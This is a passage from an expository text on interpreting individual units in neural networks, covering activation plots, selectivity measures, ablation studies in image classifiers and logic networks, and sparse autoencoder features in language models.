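Gale and colleagues conclude that calling the unit a Monarch detector is misleading. The plot supports this conclusion as far as the precision score is concerned, but the spread of the black squares doesn't settle whether activity in the unit is good evidence of a Monarch. About 94 percent of Monarchs activate the unit to some degree. If nearly all the other images gave zero, any activity at all would be strong evidence of a Monarch. The plot is too crowded to show how many of the 720,000 grey circles lie at zero.

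### A score made from averages

Gale and colleagues invented three units to show how CCMAS can go wrong. Each responds to 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes:

| Invented unit | CCMAS | Precision | Top-class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for one image and off for the other 999 | 1 | 11% | 1% |
| Active for every image in one class and off for all others | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Active for every image, but 0.1 more for one class | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

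The first unit gets a perfect score because μnotA is zero, which reduces the formula to μA divided by itself. It makes no difference that 99 of the 100 images in the class leave the unit off. (Its precision is 11 percent because the rest of its top 100 are ties at zero, and about ten of those belong to the same class by chance.)

The third unit separates its class perfectly, but its CCMAS is close to zero. With class means of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the score is 0.1/1.7, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.8 from every activation would raise it to 1. This change need not affect the rest of the network, because the biases in the next layer can compensate for a constant shift in a unit's activation. In a jittered plot, all the dots would move left by the same distance and the gap would not change. CCMAS therefore depends on how close the other classes' activations are to zero, which has little to do with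 how well the unit separates its class from them.

It can also go above 1 in fc8, where activations can be negative. Means of 10 and −1 give 11/9, or 1.22.

A unit can score almost as high for a second class as it does for its top class. When Gale and colleagues repeated the calculation with each unit's second most active class, the average CCMAS fell only from 0.844 to 0.821 in fc6 and from 0.848 to 0.831 in fc7. A CCMAS of 0.844 means that the class activates a unit about 12 times as strongly as the other images do on average, and 0.821 means about 10 times as strongly. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly, making up 14 percent of them.

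(The paper gives this unit's top-class selectivity as .001%. A class would need 100,000 images for one of them to be so small a share, so the figure is probably a proportion, equal to 0.1 percent.)

Morcos and colleagues used their selectivity index to argue that selective units are not especially important to a network's performance. They acknowledged that the index is an imperfect measure of the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Gale and colleagues suggest that the index's flaws may help explain the result. The flaws can be only part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units with information about several classes.

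### Scores that are too strict

The plots are also evidence against the Bristol group's own measures. Unit fc8.11 is the network's output for goldfinches, and prob.11 is the same output after softmax. Their top-class selectivities are 8.4 and 95.2 percent, among the highest in their layers, but the plots show that neither is localist.

In the plot of fc8.11, almost all the goldfinch images are well to the right, above most of the other images. The score of 8.4 percent misses this because the count stops at the first image of something else. In the plot of prob.11, the goldfinches are almost completely separate, but a few of them fall below a few other images, which is enough to disqualify the unit as localist. Gale and colleagues conclude that both measures are too strict or too narrow, and that the field needs new ones. (They write in one place that 10 percent of the units in prob are localist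 and in another that none are.)

Softmax widens the separation because it compares each unit's output with the other units' outputs for the same image. Suppose a photograph of another bird produces an output of 15 in the goldfinch unit and 20 in the correct unit. Its goldfinch probability would be below 1 percent. A goldfinch photograph that also produces 15 in the goldfinch unit, but no other output above 8, would have a goldfinch probability close to 1. The two dots would lie at the same value in the plot of fc8.11 and at opposite ends of the plot of prob.11.

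The localist test also gets harder to pass as the number of images grows. Suppose each image from outside a class has a one-in-a-million chance of activating a unit more strongly than the weakest member of the class. The unit would almost certainly pass with 1,000 inputs but would fail about half the time with 720,000, and a single mislabelled photograph could cause the failure. Some of the contrast between AlexNet and the memory networks may therefore come from the size of the test. Test size cannot explain the whole contrast, because the Monarch unit's overlap involves far more than a few stray images. Gale and colleagues also mention that AlexNet never has to keep several items active at once and that it is much larger than the memory networks, either of which might explain the difference.

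### Rare classes in a crowded plot

Each class makes up a tiny share of the images in these plots. Suppose a class has 1,250 images, about as many as the Monarchs, and a unit's activation exceeds some threshold for 80 percent of them but for only 0.5 percent of the other 720,286 images. An image from the class is then 160 times as likely to pass the threshold as any other image. But about 3,600 other images pass it, compared with 1,000 from the class, so the class makes up only 22 percent of the dots above the threshold.

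The picture looks quite different if the analyst plots equal numbers of images from inside and outside the class:

| Share of other images above the threshold | Class's share of the dots above it, all images | Class's share, 1,000 images from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 89% |
| 1% | 12% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 93% | Almost 100% |

In every row, 80 percent of the class passes the threshold. Readers might dismiss the unit in the third row as responding mostly to other things if they saw only the full plot, or take it for an almost perfect detector if they saw only the balanced one. Both plots are accurate, but the full plot shows how often the unit is active for something else in this collection, while the balanced plot makes it easier to compare how the two groups are distributed. But a balanced plot can miss rare exceptions. With 1,000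 images from 999 other classes, each class contributes about one dot, so a single class that the unit confuses with the target would hardly show.

Drawing order also matters. On a strip 600 pixels wide and 100 high, 720,000 one-pixel dots average 12 per pixel. If the program draws them last and they are evenly spread, they will cover practically every dot from the class of interest. If it draws the class last, in squares 4 pixels across, 1,250 images could cover more than a quarter of the strip despite being only 0.17 percent of the data. The black squares in the Monarch plot are visible across the whole range, so the program presumably drew them last. The squares reliably show where Monarchs occur but make them look much more common than they are. Plotting the class and everything else on separate strips would avoid this problem.

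The plots also leave out roughly half a million images that the network got wrong, which makes the output units look more selective. If the network counts as correct when the right class has the highest probability, then every image of anything else in the plot of prob.11 must have a goldfinch probability below 0.5, because its own class has a higher one. The omitted photographs that the network mistook for goldfinches would lie further right.

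Leaving out misclassified images doesn't weaken the finding that no hidden unit is localist, because adding images can't remove an overlap between two groups of dots. But it does limit what the plots can show about mistakes. An analyst who wanted to know whether the network fails to recognize Monarchs when fc6.1199 is inactive would need the misclassified Monarchs too.

### Do hidden units detect objects?

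Zhou and colleagues, who first wrote about "object detectors", studied a different kind of network. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training included no labels for objects, yet 141 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage seemed to detect them, judging by the workers' labels. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

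Objects also mattered to the network's answers. The researchers simplified photographs by repeatedly removing the part whose loss reduced the correct score least. The bed remained in 87 percent of the simplified bedrooms. This shows that the network relies on beds, but not that a single unit detects them.

Six of the units Zhou and colleagues found each detected a particular type of lamp, and nine detected people at different scales or doing different things. They never claimed that one unit responds to every example of an object. If a plot marked every lamp, a unit for table lamps would not respond to most of the marked images. The Monarch unit might likewise respond only to a certain pose or background.

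The two versions of precision also use different categories. The online workers could choose any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines", whereas Gale and colleagues counted only ImageNet's own classes, which split dogs into many breeds. A unit that responded equally to all dogs could have a precision near 100 percent in the first version and only a few percent in the second. The low averages for AlexNet therefore don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that around 60 percent of units in each layer had a precision above 75 percent.

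Gale and colleagues used computer-generated images to test a broader notion of what a unit responds to. For each unit, a separate network produced 100 images that strongly activated it, and 333 people judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the judges saw one for 59.3 percent of the units in fc8, but for only 4.3 percent in conv5 and 3.1 percent in fc6. Among these units, what the judges saw matched the class with the highest top-class selectivity for only 34 percent in conv5 and 23 percent in fc6. For unit conv5.183, the judges saw "dogs" and the top class was the flat-coated retriever, so some of the mismatches may reflect how finely the categories are divided.

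*Network Dissection* (2017) describes an automatic replacement for the human judges. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a deeper image classifier that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the image positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1 percent, and a second network marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

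IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either

Bau and colleagues label each unit with its best-matching concept and ignore matches with an IoU below 4 percent. If the active area and the concept each cover 1 percent of all positions, an IoU of 4 percent means that less than 8 percent of the active area lies on the concept. But a low IoU can also result from a difference in size. A concept that covers 20 percent of all positions cannot score above 5 percent, because the active area is fixed at 1 percent. The network that marks the concepts also makes mistakes, and its average IoU with human labels is only 23.4 percent for objects.

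Unit 150 scored 9 percent for airplanes. Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. They drew a jittered plot of the unit's highest activation in each of 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 others, and added density curves, the combination that should work best for two large groups. A threshold of 23.4 separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

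Bau and colleagues also plotted the activity of unit 314 in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. The unit was usually more active when the picture had a large window, and a threshold on its activity predicted large windows with 78.2 percent accuracy. But the plot and its density curves showed that the unit was inactive for many pictures with large windows, and Bau and colleagues concluded that other units might also produce windows.

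In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, the journal version of the AlexNet study, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) replied with measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of a class's images above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it. Maximum informedness, the score Martin used, is the largest difference between the two rates at any threshold. The researchers also calculated how much of a class a unit can pick out if up to 5 percent of the images above the threshold may belong to other classes. This relaxes top-class selectivity so that one stray image doesn't determine the score.

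They found that even the most selective units in AlexNet had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. The same was true of units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

The two sides disagree more about what a detector has to do than about the measurements. A balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. If unit 150 makes both kinds of error equally often, its activation is above the threshold for 85.6 percent of airplane images and 14.4 percent of all other images. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the classes are equally large, only about 1.2 percent of the images above the threshold would be airplanes, and the unit alone would be a poor way to find them.

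But the network uses this unit together with others. Each active unit of this quality raises the odds of an airplane about sixfold. If four such units were active and made their errors independently, the probability of an airplane would rise from 0.2 percent to about 71 percent. Real units are unlikely to be fully independent, so a network would probably need more of them. "Detector" is a fair name if it means a unit that contributes evidence for an object, but these results don't support the idea that a single hidden unit identifies one.

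### Plots of many units at once

A jittered plot shows only one unit, so AlexNet's fc6 layer alone would need 4,096 plots. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents an interactive tool that shows many convolutional units together. Its main display for individual units is a heatmap with a row for each unit, or channel, and a column for each image. Darker cells mean stronger responses, and images of the same class are side by side. A channel that responds to only one class appears as a dark stripe across that class's columns. By default, the tool puts the channels with the largest differences between classes at the top.

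Unlike separate jittered plots, the heatmap shows which channels respond to the same image. If two channels each miss a tenth of the shark photographs, for example, the heatmap shows whether they miss the same ones. A jittered plot, however, shows activation more precisely, because it uses position instead of colour, and it has room for many more images. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded up to 700 images from ten classes and report that loading more usually makes their display ineffective.

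A dark stripe therefore means that a channel is selective among the loaded classes. If the channel also responds strongly to one other ImageNet class, a random choice of nine comparison classes would include that class less than 1 percent of the time. Small samples of each class can also mislead. If 5.8 percent of the images in a class leave a channel inactive, as with the Monarch unit, seven random images will all activate it about two thirds of the time. A later version of the tool by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues automatically selects representative images from the whole data set. This should cover typical images better but may still miss unusual ones.

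Any plot of a convolutional unit also depends on how the analyst turns its map of activations into one number. Bau and colleagues use the highest value in the map, while Morcos and colleagues use the average. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each map has 14 × 14, or 196, positions. An image that produces an activation of 20 at one position and zero elsewhere has a maximum of 20 and an average of about 0.1, while an image that produces an activation of 1 everywhere has a maximum and an average of 1. The order of these two images on the plot therefore depends on which measure is used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that gives a single number for each input, so the maximum and the average count as two different units.

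ChannelExplorer offers four ways to summarise a map. It applies them before the activation function, and all four ignore the sign of the values. In a network with rectifiers, large negative values have no effect on the next layer, but they would still look dark in the heatmap. A dark stripe could therefore mark a class that switches the channel off. A jittered plot of the channel's activations after the rectifier would show this, as would a signed summary, which users can program themselves.

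## Whether a unit's plot shows what the unit does in the network

A jittered plot shows which inputs make a unit active. But the unit affects the network's output only through its outgoing weights, which the plot doesn't show. Two units with identical bands can therefore affect the output differently, and a unit with very clear bands may contribute nothing useful. The researchers who first interpreted bands encountered this problem when they argued about whether bands are symbols.

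### The dispute over symbols

An ordinary computer program uses symbols that stand for things, and follows rules to copy, compare and combine them. Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988 that neural networks work at a lower level, with "subsymbols", each of which is the activity of a single unit. Many subsymbols together represent what a program would represent with one symbol, and the network processes them by arithmetic.

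Berkeley used the logic network to find out what subsymbols are like in practice, because solving logic problems is clearly a symbolic task. Each dot in a jittered plot is one unit's activity for one input, so it is a subsymbol in Smolensky's sense. But each dot for unit 8, which detects connectives, also stands for a particular connective. Vera and Simon argued in 1993 that any pattern that can designate or denote something is a symbol. By their definition these dots are symbols too, and Berkeley concluded that the difference between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had supposed.

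Berkeley said this conclusion depends on how "symbol" is defined. Touretzky and Pomerleau also required symbols to have "combinatorial power", and Berkeley accepted that the dots do not meet this requirement. He did not choose between the definitions and claimed only a prima facie case that networks are symbolic systems.

In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999), Darren Piercey and Michael Dawson replied that unit 8 is a rare case. They argued that in most value unit networks, a single band doesn't stand for anything a program would represent with a symbol, and a recognisable concept emerges only from bands in several units. They also objected that Vera and Simon's definition covers what a symbol stands for but leaves out the operations on it. They quoted Fodor and Pylyshyn's example that "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary", but a unit for "has a handle" is not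 a constituent of the concept "cup" in anything like the same way.

The objection about operations mostly rests on a preference for the stricter definition, which Berkeley had left open. In a longer reply in 2001, Dawson and Piercey added the more damaging objection that a band can designate one thing to a researcher and another to the output units. A researcher can look up which inputs belong to a band, but an output unit receives only the activation multiplied by a weight and added to the contributions of other units. So even under Vera and Simon's loose definition, a label that works for the researcher may not describe what the band designates to the rest of the network.

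### Finding Victoria's father

Piercey and Dawson's main example is the kinship network, which was trained on 312 questions about six identical family trees. Each family has 12 people in three generations. Nine output units encode the answer: three for the family, one for gender, two for the generation and three that help to identify the person within it. Training took 2,734 passes through the questions and stopped when every output was within 0.1 of its target.

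Units 0 and 4 identify the family. The other four hidden units ignore it and deal with positions in the family tree. In one family, Victoria is the daughter of Christopher and Penelope, and her husband James is the son of Andrew and Christine. The question "Who is Victoria's father?" puts those four units in these bands:

| Unit and band | Questions in the band, all families | What they ask for |
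|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, band A | 156 | A relative other than an aunt or uncle |
| Unit 2, band B | 12 | Victoria's mother or father |
| Unit 3, band D | 36 | A parent of Victoria or James, Andrew's wife or Christine's husband |
| Unit 5, band A | 156 | A male relative |

Christopher is the only person who fits all four bands, though no single band identifies him. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding: each unit responds to a broad range of cases, and the overlap between several units identifies one of them. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, only unit 5 changes band. It moves to band H, which contains questions about the mothers of Victoria and James, and Penelope becomes the only person who fits all four bands.

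The published bands imply that a person could answer this question from two of the four units. Band B of unit 2 leaves only Christopher and Penelope, and band A of unit 5 rules out Penelope. Units 1 and 3 add nothing here, but they must matter for other questions, because 240 of the 312 fall into a band of unit 2 that has no definite features.

Unit 2 is also easier to understand if its bands are sorted by answer instead of by question. Bands B and C contain the 36 questions whose answer is Christopher or Penelope, or their counterparts in the other families. Bands D and E contain the 36 whose answer is Andrew or Christine. All the answers in band A belong to later generations. Band C mixes questions about Arthur's parents, Christopher's wife and Penelope's husband, but the answers all come from one couple in the oldest generation.

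The output units have to produce the generation and the person, so the simpler description is probably closer to how they use unit 2. This supports Dawson and Piercey's point about the two kinds of content. Definite features describe only what the inputs in a band have in common, and an analyst who relies on them alone can miss what those inputs have in common with respect to the answer.

### Why the "Family 5" band is not enough

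A researcher could tell from a dot in band D of unit 4 alone that the question was about family 5. Piercey and Dawson argue that the network still needs unit 0, because unit 4 would not produce the correct family code on its own if someone ablated unit 0. They infer this from how the network represents families and do not report running the ablation.

The argument is plausible because unit 4 is near zero for families 2, 3 and 4, so the output units depend on unit 0 to tell those three apart. The codes for these families are 0 1 0, 0 1 1 and 1 0 0, and each of the three bits varies among them. All three family output units therefore need a substantial weight from unit 0. These weights are the same when the question is about family 5, so removing unit 0 would take away a contribution the output units normally receive.

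We can estimate the effect on the first bit, which is on for families 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the six bands of unit 0 are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 in letter order, which puts family 2 at 0.4, family 5 at 0.6 and family 4 at 1. The output unit has to be above 0.9 for family 4, so its net input must be within 0.18 of the value that gives peak output. It has to be below 0.1 for family 2, so its net input must be at least 0.86 from that value. If the other hidden units make no difference, the step from 0.4 to 1 in unit 0 has to change the net input by at least 0.67, so the weight must be at least 1.1 in size. Removing unit 0 would also move the net input for family 5 by at least 0.67, and the output would fall from above 0.9 to 0.47 or less.

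An output of 0.47 is wrong with a cut-off of 0.5 and right with a cut-off of 0.4. The same issue came up when Dawson and Piercey supported their 2001 reply with lesioning studies, in which they damaged networks and counted the errors. Berkeley repeated the lesions in 2006 and reported that the effects were an artefact of Dawson and Piercey's threshold. The significant effects disappeared with a threshold much closer to the one in the original studies. This weakens the experimental support for Dawson and Piercey's position but not the kinship argument, which rests on the weights the output units need.

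### Removing units from a logic network

Medler and colleagues ran ablations on their two logic networks, one with value units and one with logistic units. They forced a hidden unit to produce zero for every input, presented all the problems again and counted the wrong answers. They repeated this for each of the nine hidden units. There are 192 problems for each connective:

| Unit removed | Connectives it responded to | Errors on "or" | Errors on "if … then" | Errors on "not both … and" |
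|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value unit H5 | "if … then" and "not both … and" | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Value unit H6 | "not both … and" | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Value unit H8 | No interpretable structure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic unit H2 | "if … then" and "or" | 167 | 150 | 0 |
| Logistic unit H8 | "if … then" and "not both … and" | 0 | 163 | 144 |

The errors match the units' activity in every row except the first. A researcher who looked only at the errors would call H5 an "if … then" unit and miss its response to the other connective, while one who looked only at its activity would expect removing H5 to cause errors on both connectives. Medler and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should be very careful about inferring how the brain is organised from what patients can no longer do.

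Part of the mismatch could come from setting the unit to zero, which changes its activation much more on some inputs than on others. In the 1995 logic network, setting unit 8 to zero would lower its activation by only 0.03 on the "or" problems but by 0.82 on the "not both … and" problems. The errors could then be limited to one connective even if the network used all three bands. This would happen with H5 if its activation for "not both … and" were low, or if H6 gave the output units enough evidence without H5. A jittered plot helps interpret an ablation because it shows how far setting the unit to zero moves each dot.

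Medler and colleagues also found that in the value unit network, units with more variable activations caused more errors when removed. The variance of a unit's activations, which appears in a jittered plot as sideways spread, accounted for 81 percent of the variation in total errors. In the logistic network it accounted for only 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. This difference may be partly due to removing units by setting their activations to zero. A value unit with little variance is usually near zero already, so removing it this way changes almost nothing. A logistic unit can have little variance because it is always near 0.9, and setting it to zero removes a constant that the next layer relies on.

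These numbers come from only one logic network of each type, so they could be peculiar to those networks. A simpler task had a larger sample of 20 networks, each with 16 hidden value units. These networks copied an eight-bit pattern but flipped the last three bits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. On average, removing a unit did more harm to the exceptions for 4.8 of the 16 units, more harm to the ordinary patterns for 3.9, about equal harm to both for 4.8 and no harm for 2.6. In the one network described in detail, the three units with no interpretable structure caused no substantial errors when removed.

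Setting a unit to zero is only one way to damage a network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list others, such as cutting connections, scaling weights and adding noise to weights or activations. They note that researchers have often assumed these methods to have equivalent effects. But Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their mean activation did more damage than holding them at zero. A unit's mean can fall in an empty part of its plot, as it does for unit 8, and holding the unit there sends the output units a signal they never received in training.

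### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than other units in three image classifiers. One had two hidden layers and recognised handwritten digits, one had 11 layers and sorted the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and one had 50 layers and sorted ImageNet photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero (one whole feature map in the convolutional networks) and measured how much this increased the test loss, the network's error on images not used in training.

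In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective maps were not more important either. Depth may exaggerate the negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while ablations did more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers had none.

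Total loss can hide damage to a single class. If removing a unit from a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes makes it fail on half the images in one class, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 follow-up in which Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often offset the loss. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

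Martin studied this last point directly by removing units and measuring how important each was for each class. A unit's importance for a class was only weakly associated with its selectivity for that class, and units were rarely most important for the class they were most selective for. He concludes that claims about a unit's function based on selectivity alone may be unreliable.

A unit can matter more for classifying inputs that activate it weakly than for inputs that activate it strongly. Suppose a unit in a digit classifier has an activation of 0.9 for sevens and 0.4 for ones, and adds twice its activation to the score of the correct digit. Removing it lowers the score for sevens by 1.8 and the score for ones by 0.8. If the sevens were ahead of the next-best digit by 3 points and the ones by only 0.5, the network would still recognise the sevens but get the ones wrong. In its jittered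 plot, though, the unit would look like a unit for sevens. The plot doesn't show the lead over the next-best digit, which depends on all the other units.

These studies measured selectivity for classes, but selectivity for simpler features may be a better guide to importance. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that removing units tuned to edge orientation harmed classification more than removing weakly tuned units. The results for language are mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, while a study of a well-known "sentiment neuron" had ambiguous results.

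### Copies that hide each other

An important unit can also look useless when it is removed on its own. Suppose five units all signal that a picture contains a wheel, and the network recognises cars as long as at least two of them are active. Removing four would stop the network recognising cars, but removing any one causes no errors, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

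Testing every combination of units is impractical because a layer of 4,096 units, such as AlexNet's fc6, has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three. Researchers often remove units cumulatively instead, in random order or in order of selectivity. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity did not predict the effect of removing single units, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. But the group's cumulative removals suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos cite this study and one by Meyes and colleagues as evidence that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading.

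Morcos and colleagues found signs of such copies in networks trained to classify digits with 10, 20 or 30 percent dropout, on images with either correct or random labels. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached roughly the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised random labels. The researchers had expected this pattern if memorising networks make just enough copies to withstand dropout. In such a network, the effect of removing a unit depends on how many of its copies have already been removed.

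### Training networks to be less selective

Even an ablation that caused a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that a network had to learn selective units. The other weights developed while the unit was there, and a network trained without it might have found another solution. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

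Mean selectivity here is the index that Morcos and colleagues used, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Training reduces the loss, so a negative α makes units less selective and a positive α makes them more selective. The researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 copies of the network for each setting.

An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent without the extra term. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Further reductions did increasing harm to accuracy only when selectivity was below about 0.10. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy,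 and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

Making units more selective lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. With α at 5, the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. At a setting that already reduced accuracy, most units were still active for at least 80 percent of the images, so the decline did not come from units getting high selectivity scores by being silent for almost every image.

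Because a constant shift in a unit's activations changes this index, a network could satisfy the extra term just by raising its units' baseline activity. Leavitt and Morcos compared the activity of whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores constant shifts and rotations. The less selective networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, which rules out a baseline shift as the whole explanation. A different selectivity measure also showed the reduction in selectivity.

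They also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from single units to combinations of units. For each layer, they looked for the weighted sums of activations that best separated the classes. These sums also became less selective, so the extra term had reduced selectivity more generally. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the sums hardly changed. Jittered plots of single units in those layers could show the classes overlapping more than before, while a weighted sum of the same units separated them about as well as before.

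These experiments show that image classifiers can do without much of the class selectivity they normally learn. They don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, because the less selective networks learned different weights. The experiments also tested only convolutional networks and class selectivity.

### Information in a unit and its use

A jittered plot with labelled dots shows what someone could infer about an input from one unit's activation. In the 1995 logic network, unit 8's activation is enough to identify the connective in all 576 problems. This would still be true if ablating the unit caused no errors, because the rest of the network might not use that information.

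To find out whether the network uses a particular gap, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the network's answer changes. Setting the activation to zero is a crude test because it moves some bands a long way and others hardly at all. A more specific test would present an "or" problem, move unit 8 from 0.03 to 0.11 and leave the other hidden units unchanged. If the network then responds more as it does to an "if … then" problem, it uses the gap between those two bands. If the response stays the same, the gap may still matter for other problems, or other units may carry the same information.

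Unit 8's outgoing weights give some indication of whether the gap between its two lower bands can affect the output. If the logic network's output units have to meet the same standard as those in the kinship network, their net input must change by at least 0.67 to turn a clear 1 into a clear 0. The two bands are only 0.08 apart, so unit 8's weight to an output unit would have to be more than 8 in magnitude for the gap alone to reverse the output. With smaller weights, the gap could decide an answer only in combination with other units, as in the kinship network.

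## Activity distributions in language models and sparse autoencoders

The jittered plots of AlexNet were already crowded with about 720,000 images, and units in language models have far more activations to plot. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every hidden unit has an activation for every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small model with 512 hidden units but compared activity over about 40 million tokens. On a strip 600 pixels wide and 100 high, 40 million one-pixel dots would average 667 per pixel.

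Larger models also have too many units to inspect one by one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and about 2 million hidden units. Looking at each unit's plot for ten seconds would take about 230 days without a break.

### Counting tokens instead of drawing them

A histogram avoids overplotting, but at this scale the bar at zero makes the other bars too short to see. Suppose a rectifier unit is active on 0.1 percent of 40 million tokens. If the bar for the inactive tokens is 250 pixels high, the 40,000 active tokens would make a bar a quarter of a pixel high, even if they all fell into one interval.

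An analyst can leave out the zeros and report their share separately, or plot the logarithm of each count. On a logarithmic scale with the same 250-pixel bar at zero, a bar for 1,000 tokens is 99 pixels high and a bar for 10 tokens is 33. Small groups become visible, as stray dots are in a jittered plot, but the heights are no longer proportional to the number of tokens. Colours stacked within a bar are even more misleading. If the 1,000 tokens are split evenly between English and Korean, the lower colour fills 90 percent of the bar.

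A histogram also doesn't show which input produced each activation. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by dividing the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampling examples from each. Their earlier work had relied mostly on the strongest examples, which can make a unit that responds to several things look as if it responds to only one. Lists of top images for AlexNet units had the same weakness. Equal intervals matter because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so a plain random sample of active tokens might contain no strong ones. However, the examples don't show how many tokens each interval contains, so a reader still needs the histogram.

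### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

One unit in Anthropic's small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has units by giving each thing its own combination of units. This is a distributed code like the one in Rosenblatt's example of the triangle and the square, and it becomes ambiguous in the same way when many things are present at once. It works as long as each thing is rare, because few then occur together.

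Bricken and colleagues found that training can favour polysemantic units even without superposition. They give the example of a model with a single unit that is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A to D, and a different token follows each. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

| Unit is on in | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
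|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A's token, with certainty | One third each for the other three tokens | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | Half each for A's and B's tokens | Half each for C's and D's tokens | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The unit that mixes two contexts gives the lower loss. This helps explain why the group failed to get clean units by training models to keep only a few units active at a time.

### Plotting a learned feature

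Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. For each token, the autoencoder receives the list x of the 512 units' activations and calculates a much longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then uses them to rebuild the original list:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ holds the weights that detect the feature, and dᵢ is a fixed list of 512 numbers giving the feature's contribution to each unit. The biases are b and cᵢ. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. The main autoencoder in the study had 4,096 features and was trained on 8 billion lists of activations.

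A learned feature is thus also a rectifier unit, but in the autoencoder rather than the language model. Its plot depends on the number of features and the size of the penalty, both of which the researchers choose. The plot also does not show activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues put the reconstructed activations back into the model, the 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of the hidden layer's contribution to prediction, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

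Learned features were much easier to interpret than units. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and units without knowing which were which. On a scale with a maximum of 14, the median was 12 for features and 0 for units, which means he could not form a hypothesis about the typical unit. Intervals of stronger activation fitted the proposed meanings better than intervals of weaker activation.

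### What "density" means on a dashboard

Neuronpedia, a public website, shows learned features on pages called dashboards. The dashboard for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B model gives its "Activations Density" as 0.237 percent. Bricken and colleagues define a feature's density as the fraction of tokens on which its activation is not zero. "Density" has a different meaning in "density curve" and in the Alberta group's "jittered density plot".

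The dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so a density of 0.237 percent comes to about 7,500 tokens. Density measures only the share of tokens with nonzero activations, so it would be the same whether those activations were nearly equal, spread evenly over a wide range or split into two groups.

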